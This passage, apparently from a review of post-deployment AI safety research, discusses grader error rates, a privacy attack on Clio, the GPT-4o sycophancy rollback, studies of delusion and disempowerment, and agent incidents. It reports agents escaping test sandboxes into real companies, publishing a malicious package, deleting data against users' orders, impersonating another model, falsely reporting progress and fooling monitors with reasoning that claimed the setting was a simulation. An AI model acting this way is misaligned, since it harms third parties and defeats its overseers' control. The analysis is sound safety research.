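An error of ten percentage points in the share of failures caught hardly changes the estimate, but an error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate either doubles it or makes it negative, which is impossible. The formula subtracts the false alarms (about 100) from all the flags (about 109), so even a small error in the number of false alarms can be larger than the 9 flags that are left.

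To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 380,000 conversations in which nothing went wrong. Even then, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about zero to 21 per 100,000.

It takes much less work for people to check only the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 109 conversations, confirm 9 failures, and divide by 0.9, the share of failures the grader catches, to get 10. The false-alarm rate then no longer matters. However, someone has to read private conversations, and the estimate depends on knowing the share caught. To measure that share from ordinary traffic, people would have to find the one missed failure among almost 99,900 unflagged conversations. In practice, researchers usually measure it on failures they have already collected, which may be easier to recognise than the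 ones they haven't.

AI graders can catch a very low share of failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, they detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If a grader that catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms reports a failure rate of 10%, the true rate is 50%. If it reports zero, scaling up the result still gives zero, so the formula can't estimate how many failures were missed. A low reported rate limits how many false alarms there can be, but it's weak evidence that failures are rare.

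Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and puts requests that broke its election rules at about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations in a sample of that size. A grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 50,000 could produce all five by mistake. Even if all five were genuine, they would be too few for a precise estimate.

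Pinterest shows one way to manage these problems in daily use. Its graders label a sample that deliberately includes more high-risk posts, and the company corrects the estimate for the imbalance. Before relying on a grader, the company compares its labels with the majority verdict of three people. Dobi and colleagues write the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, and they treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked it. This caution makes sense because if the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the reported failure rate would rise by 18% even though the model had not changed.

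Comparisons between two models are more reliable than the failure rates themselves. If the grader makes the same errors on both models, the false alarms largely cancel out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. But a new model's writing style may trigger more false alarms, and then they won't cancel out.

### The privacy objection

Users may reasonably object to a company analysing conversations they thought were private, even if only a machine reads them. Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model leaves private details out of the summaries, the tool discards small clusters, a model writes the cluster descriptions without identifying anyone, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

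Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations, using an AI auditor to look for details that could identify a person or small group. It found such details in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of a separate set of difficult examples.

Those figures don't apply to Anthropic's safety investigations, which skip the minimum cluster size and the final audit so that staff can find and ban abusive accounts. Authorised staff can trace the results back to individual users. Privacy therefore depends on who has access and how well Anthropic enforces its rules.

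Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, even for ordinary research. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative based on *differential privacy*, which strictly limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. This would protect privacy better, but it would also prevent researchers from reporting a failure that occurred only once, since such a report depends on a single conversation.

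Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that the lack of a guarantee matters. They added their own conversations to a local copy of Clio and recovered private medical details from other, artificial chats. The attack succeeded far less often in larger samples, although a few chats remained exposed. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against the real system, because an outsider wouldn't know when sampling was happening, and the planted conversations would have to be selected from an enormous volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers.

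Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They could not identify any, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not adequately rule out their attack, since outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's design and plant conversations. For now, the danger to any one user in a large study is probably small, but it could grow as Anthropic publishes more results and lets more outsiders influence the questions.

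### Conversations missing from the data

Privacy rules and contracts also determine which conversations researchers can study. Tamkin and colleagues published results only for users of the free and Pro versions of Claude. They left out business customers, including companies that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some of that software traffic, but not customers with *zero data retention*, whose conversations the company doesn't keep. The 2026 pilot excluded business customers too, and its coding sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Sheahan likewise used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it. Deleted chats can also disappear from the data, depending on how long a company keeps copies.

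A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from missing conversations. Suppose 60% of conversations are available for research and contain 10 failures per 100,000, while the other 40% contain 30 per 100,000. The true overall rate is 18, but a larger sample of the available conversations will only give a more precise estimate of 10. Researchers can adjust for differences they can see, such as language or product, but not for the content of chats that users have deleted, which may well be the most sensitive ones.

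The sampling method also affects how often researchers find a failure. In some of its studies, Anthropic sampled individual responses and retrieved the conversations they came from, which made long conversations more likely to appear. In others, it sampled whole conversations, giving short and long ones an equal chance. If a failure tends to develop late in long conversations, the first method will find more of it, so the two rates aren't comparable, even though neither is wrong.

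The gap in business data matters for safety because criminals sometimes steal a company's login details and use its account, which is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, while checking it for misuse. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The system's stated purpose is to detect misuse, so it won't necessarily give researchers a representative sample of how businesses use the models.

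## What failures have appeared in conversations with users?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. It is the best documented case of a chatbot failure that got through testing before release. The problem was often visible in a single reply, but researchers have since studied harms that are harder to see, such as delusions and dependence on a model, which can take months to develop.

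### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Excessive agreement and flattery is called *sycophancy*. The updated GPT-4o praised its users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traces this to a combination of changes in post-training. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to agree too much. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

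The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users in a small trial preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

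The only warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees also recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI heard a warning and released the model anyway because the numbers from users looked good.

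The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

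### What testing could have caught

A larger user trial would probably only have measured more precisely whether people liked the model. They did like it, perhaps partly because it flattered them. A short trial also couldn't show how months of constant validation might affect someone. In its first statement about the failure, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

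The flattery was easy to detect. Users complained right away, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A tester could have asked a similar question before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. The test was therefore missing because of an oversight, not because testing couldn't have caught the problem.

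OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is easier to understand. Experts may dislike a change of style that turns out to be harmless, and a company that delayed a launch every time testers had a vague feeling would release very little. But OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". This was a routine update, so a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm.

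OpenAI caught this obvious failure within two days of monitoring, but it had been slower to notice a milder form. It restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

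### Which of the promised changes followed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes to how it tests and releases models. The public record shows progress on at least four of them.

| Promise in May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | OpenAI published results with GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Broaden its fixed tests of behaviour | It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025 |
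| Explain the known limitations of small updates | It published a system card for a ChatGPT update in August 2026, including scores that had got worse |
| Let behavioural problems block a launch, even when user trials look good | It introduced a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra in 2026, but released the August 2026 update despite a worse score on self-harm |

OpenAI also made two promises that are harder for outsiders to check: to give hands-on testing more weight in its decisions, and "in some cases" to let interested users try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.

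The sycophancy test has produced the clearest results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The trials are useful evidence because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the better test score alone might have meant only that the model had learned to satisfy the grader.

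The August 2026 update was harder to reconcile with the promise about blocking launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. In this test, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

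As in the decision of April 2025, good results from users outweighed a warning. However, the 2026 trial looked for harmful responses, which makes it much better evidence than a measure of approval. Harmful responses are so rare in ordinary use that a small trial could miss even a doubling in their rate, so how much the trial can show depends on its size.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

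By October 2025, OpenAI was measuring a kind of user distress that it had not looked for that spring. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the model. It also compares an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
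|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Unlike the user figure for suicide, the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row.

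These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been in distress anyway, and a transcript can't establish a diagnosis. The estimates are also imprecise, as OpenAI acknowledges, because signs this rare are hard to count.

The automated scores suggest that the October update nearly solved the problem, but the clinicians saw a smaller improvement. The two comparisons use different older models, so their results can't be directly compared. Even so, the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies to difficult conversations than with GPT-4o, which leaves about half or more of them. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so any test in this area relies on an uncertain standard.

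An earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at users' wellbeing more directly. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. The more humanlike voice mode made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

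### When users give up their own judgement

Anthropic has studied a harm that need not involve a crisis, in which people let a model decide what they believe, value or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call this *disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three forms of it:

- *Reality distortion* means that the user comes to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against them.
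- *Value judgement distortion* means that the user adopts moral verdicts they don't really share, such as Claude's view that a partner is "toxic".
- *Action distortion* means that the user does something at odds with their own values, such as sending a message written by Claude that they would never have written themselves.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For example, it was to rate reality distortion as severe only if Claude had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information in the conversation.

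Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each form. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

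In some conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent romantic interests or relatives a message Claude wrote, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since the study could count such cases only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation. Most of these users had asked for Claude's verdict or instructions, and few pushed back.

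The differences between topics are more reliable than the rates. More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement. If the grader wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it reported. The study also excludes business customers and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone grows more dependent over several months.

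Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, approval fell below average, but users who had adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations highly. This evidence from another company supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure. A developer that rewards a model for user approval may reward some of the conversations that harm people.

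Anthropic trains Claude using a *preference model* rather than directly on raw ratings. This model learns to predict which responses people should prefer, and supplies the reward in training. To see what such a model encourages, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had a preference model choose among up to 32 of Claude's responses to each. Its choices did not greatly increase or reduce the share of disempowering answers, so training with it would not reliably fix the problem.

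In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

### What happened to people who were harmed

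Studies of randomly sampled conversations find few severe cases and can't follow them for long. Two studies from 2026 instead began with people who reported harm. These studies can't show how common such harm is, but they reveal more about how it develops.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI grader to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

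After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to become attached. Participants had about 250 conversations each on average, and some developed elaborate rituals to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. A test limited to one conversation would miss this behavior.

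*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, The Human Line Project, had collected through its website. Just over half came from the affected people themselves, and the rest from people close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Among the 64 reports that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months.

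Most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released both the sycophantic update and a memory feature that worked across conversations that April, but they acknowledge that growing use of chatbots could also explain the timing. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, so it can't explain six months of cases by itself. The earlier version that replaced it was also sycophantic and may have contributed more.

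The two studies are not fully independent, because Moore and colleagues also received some of their chat histories through The Human Line Project. Nobody verified the 185 reports medically, and people who join a support group for chatbot harm are likely to blame the chatbot. Still, the chat histories contain messages in which chatbots encouraged delusions, which is evidence that a survey alone could not provide.

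### Tests for harm that builds up slowly

The findings suggest that developers need to test much longer interactions. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues for using data that reflects how vulnerable people use chatbots over long periods. General collections of chat logs don't cover the same topics and emotional dynamics.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. For example, a question about medication might seem harmless unless ChatGPT knows that the user expressed suicidal thoughts the day before. In tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52%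 for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain.

By September 2026, the tests for Astra included conversations in which usually no single message revealed the user's harmful intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, but they concern acute danger. A user who gradually stops seeing friends may never say anything that sounds like an emergency. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

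### Ordinary failures

Most of the failures that Sheahan's graders found in ChatGPT conversations were less serious, and some would have been hard to recognise without the user's response. Sheahan presents them as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are.

In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and said when it would be finished. The user waited for hours, asked it to go faster and asked where the work was. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and finally said that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

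Another user wanted an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether to delete only the cells in certain columns or the entire rows. ChatGPT assumed the user meant entire rows and wrote the macro without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that it had deleted all their data.

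A third user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a different earthquake somewhere else. When the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in their area.

### Why these failures were hard to see before release

Some failures reached users because nobody had written a suitable test. Examples include GPT-4o's sycophancy and calculator hacking. Invented progress is probably another, because a tester can ask a model for work it can't do and see whether it admits this. OpenAI has already run a similar test for coding, in which it gave its models programming tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome. Its o3 model responded deceptively in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for the GPT-5 reasoning model. Failures like these are fairly easy to test for once somebody has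 noticed them.

Delusions and emotional reliance are harder to find before release because they often develop over many turns or many conversations. In Anthropic's data, reality distortion usually worsened as a conversation went on. Tests with simulated users can reproduce some of this, but they can't show how a year of daily use affects a person's friendships or work.

Other failures became clear only from what the user did or said later. The Excel macro would have been correct for someone who wanted to delete entire rows, and a drafted message to a former partner may look reasonable until the sender regrets it. Developers would struggle to think of all such cases in advance, but they can turn them into tests afterwards, for example by checking whether a model asks before it writes code that deletes data.

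People close to a user may notice a false belief even when the user's reaction doesn't reveal it. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, relatives and others close to the affected person described a loss of insight more often than the affected people did, by 38 percentage points.

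## What has gone wrong when AI agents act on real systems?

An AI agent can delete files, publish code or contact strangers by itself, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm through what a person does after reading its answer. Much of the evidence about harmful actions by agents comes from screenshots that users post online and from developers' searches of their own records. Some of the most serious cases of 2026 happened during safety tests in which models had access to the real internet, sometimes by accident.

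### What users report in public

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, has studied the screenshots. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for signs of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. They searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four stages:

1. They collected posts that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
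2. A cheap AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. That left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot more plausibly explained by scheming or something related to it than by an ordinary error. The evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source slightly doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

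In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. In another incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

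Neither agent hid what it was doing, so neither case clearly fits the definition of scheming. The study also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or against the user's wishes, not both. Some incidents did involve deception. For example, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

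The most damaging incidents are often the hardest to interpret. One coding agent deleted a company's entire production system, including two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a misunderstood instruction could explain such a case just as well as a hidden goal. They found no catastrophic scheming, and most of the harm was limited or reversible.

The scoring may also have produced many false alarms. On 52 posts that two experts had scored, Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect an error rate of one in 400, and if Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to that share of the 183,420 posts, about half of the 895 reports would be mistakes.

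### Why a fivefold rise is not a rate

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Meanwhile, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. If the incidents had mostly been false alarms occurring at a constant rate per post, they should also have risen about 1.7-fold. This is decent evidence that people were posting more convincing examples, as well as talking more about the subject.

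Neither figure shows how often an agent misbehaves, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents carried out. If they performed 1 million tasks in the first month and 5 million in the last, the rate would have barely changed, from 65 to 64 incidents per million tasks. If the number of tasks had only doubled, the rate would have risen to about two and a half times its initial level.

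Several new agents and coding models came out during those five months, so use may have grown a lot. People may also have become more likely to post screenshots after seeing others do it. Many incidents are never posted on X, partly because professional developers often can't share their employers' transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card reports on medicines, which have the same weakness.

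The study also found that some models wrongly concluded they were in a test and changed their behaviour to suit it. That mistake had much more serious consequences in the incidents Anthropic discovered a few months later.

### Four tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown security flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

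Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and within two days found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. All three came from *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must hack into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

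In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. The same outside company had built all the exercises, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise, besides the open internet connection | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model planned an attack that used a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
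| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read a person's private information | The model used up its allowance of text |

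These failures happened during pre-release evaluations, but they are relevant to post-deployment research because a mistake exposed the models to real companies and consequences, which testers normally try to imitate. Anthropic's earlier audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

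### Searching old transcripts

The fourth incident shows that a retrospective search can miss incidents. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's July search overlooked the group of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was preparing to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

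This result makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many comparable incidents, but it doesn't rule that out. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

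What a model writes about its actions can also mislead AI reviewers. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning.

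### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target.

In September, Anthropic conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents partly to the models' *biased reasoning*, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, meaning they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

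The new explanation rests largely on *resampling*. Researchers restart a model from some point in the original transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. This lets them test the reasons the model gave for its actions.

Replays of the episode cast doubt on Mythos 5's stated reason. Just before the point where the model committed to publishing the malicious package, researchers added evidence that it was on the real internet. This raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. It stopped using the original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

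Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real when it was not in the middle of an attack. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in the results of only about 1% of its actions.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming, without checking, that it had permission to attack the company. In answers to follow-up questions, it usually said that the company was real and that it had this permission. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, but the model did respond to rules. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

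The research model's decision to stop proved less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model recognised the real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when researchers gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its original target. The model seems to have carried on partly because it had no acceptable way to give up.

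Instructions also became less effective as an agent kept working. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A short test could easily miss this effect.

Anthropic acknowledges that the replays begin in the middle of an attack, so a model may continue bad behaviour partly because the transcript already contains so much of it. Anthropic also inspected the models' internal activity and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but it considers those results inconclusive.

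### How other models behaved in similar tests

Anthropic built new tests with simulated tools to find out whether the behaviour was limited to a few transcripts. One was a misconfigured hacking exercise that the models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside company's system. Another test gave the models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of their *sandbox*, the isolated environment they were working in.

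| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also describes it as the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests but still took severely harmful actions in almost a third of the hacking runs.

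The percentages don't predict how often this would happen in real use, because an AI tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks were impossible to complete within the rules. Also, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Acting recklessly in a simulation is still worrying, because a model can wrongly decide it is in one, as Mythos 5 had done. But the test can't show what these models would do if they knew the people and systems were real.

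A third test reproduced parts of the attack on Hugging Face in simplified form. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that flawed training can produce such behaviour, though it doesn't show what caused OpenAI's incident.

### The British incident

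In August, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed a similar case at the institute. In this case, the institute had deliberately given models internet access to learn what they could do in conditions like those of a capable attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. The agent had used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

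The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, it found 19 actions that were outside the exercise's intended limits and directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

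Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. Such interaction between agents is a new kind of problem because testing one agent at a time can't detect it.

UK AISI found that the activity caused no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. The institute's general monitoring caught the activity after it had begun. Nobody had set up a monitor to watch this exercise and block actions outside its limits.

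### A false tip about a murder

Some tests that were not about hacking also went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, some involving US government websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

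On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about a real unsolved killing. It was taking a test that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the killing, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

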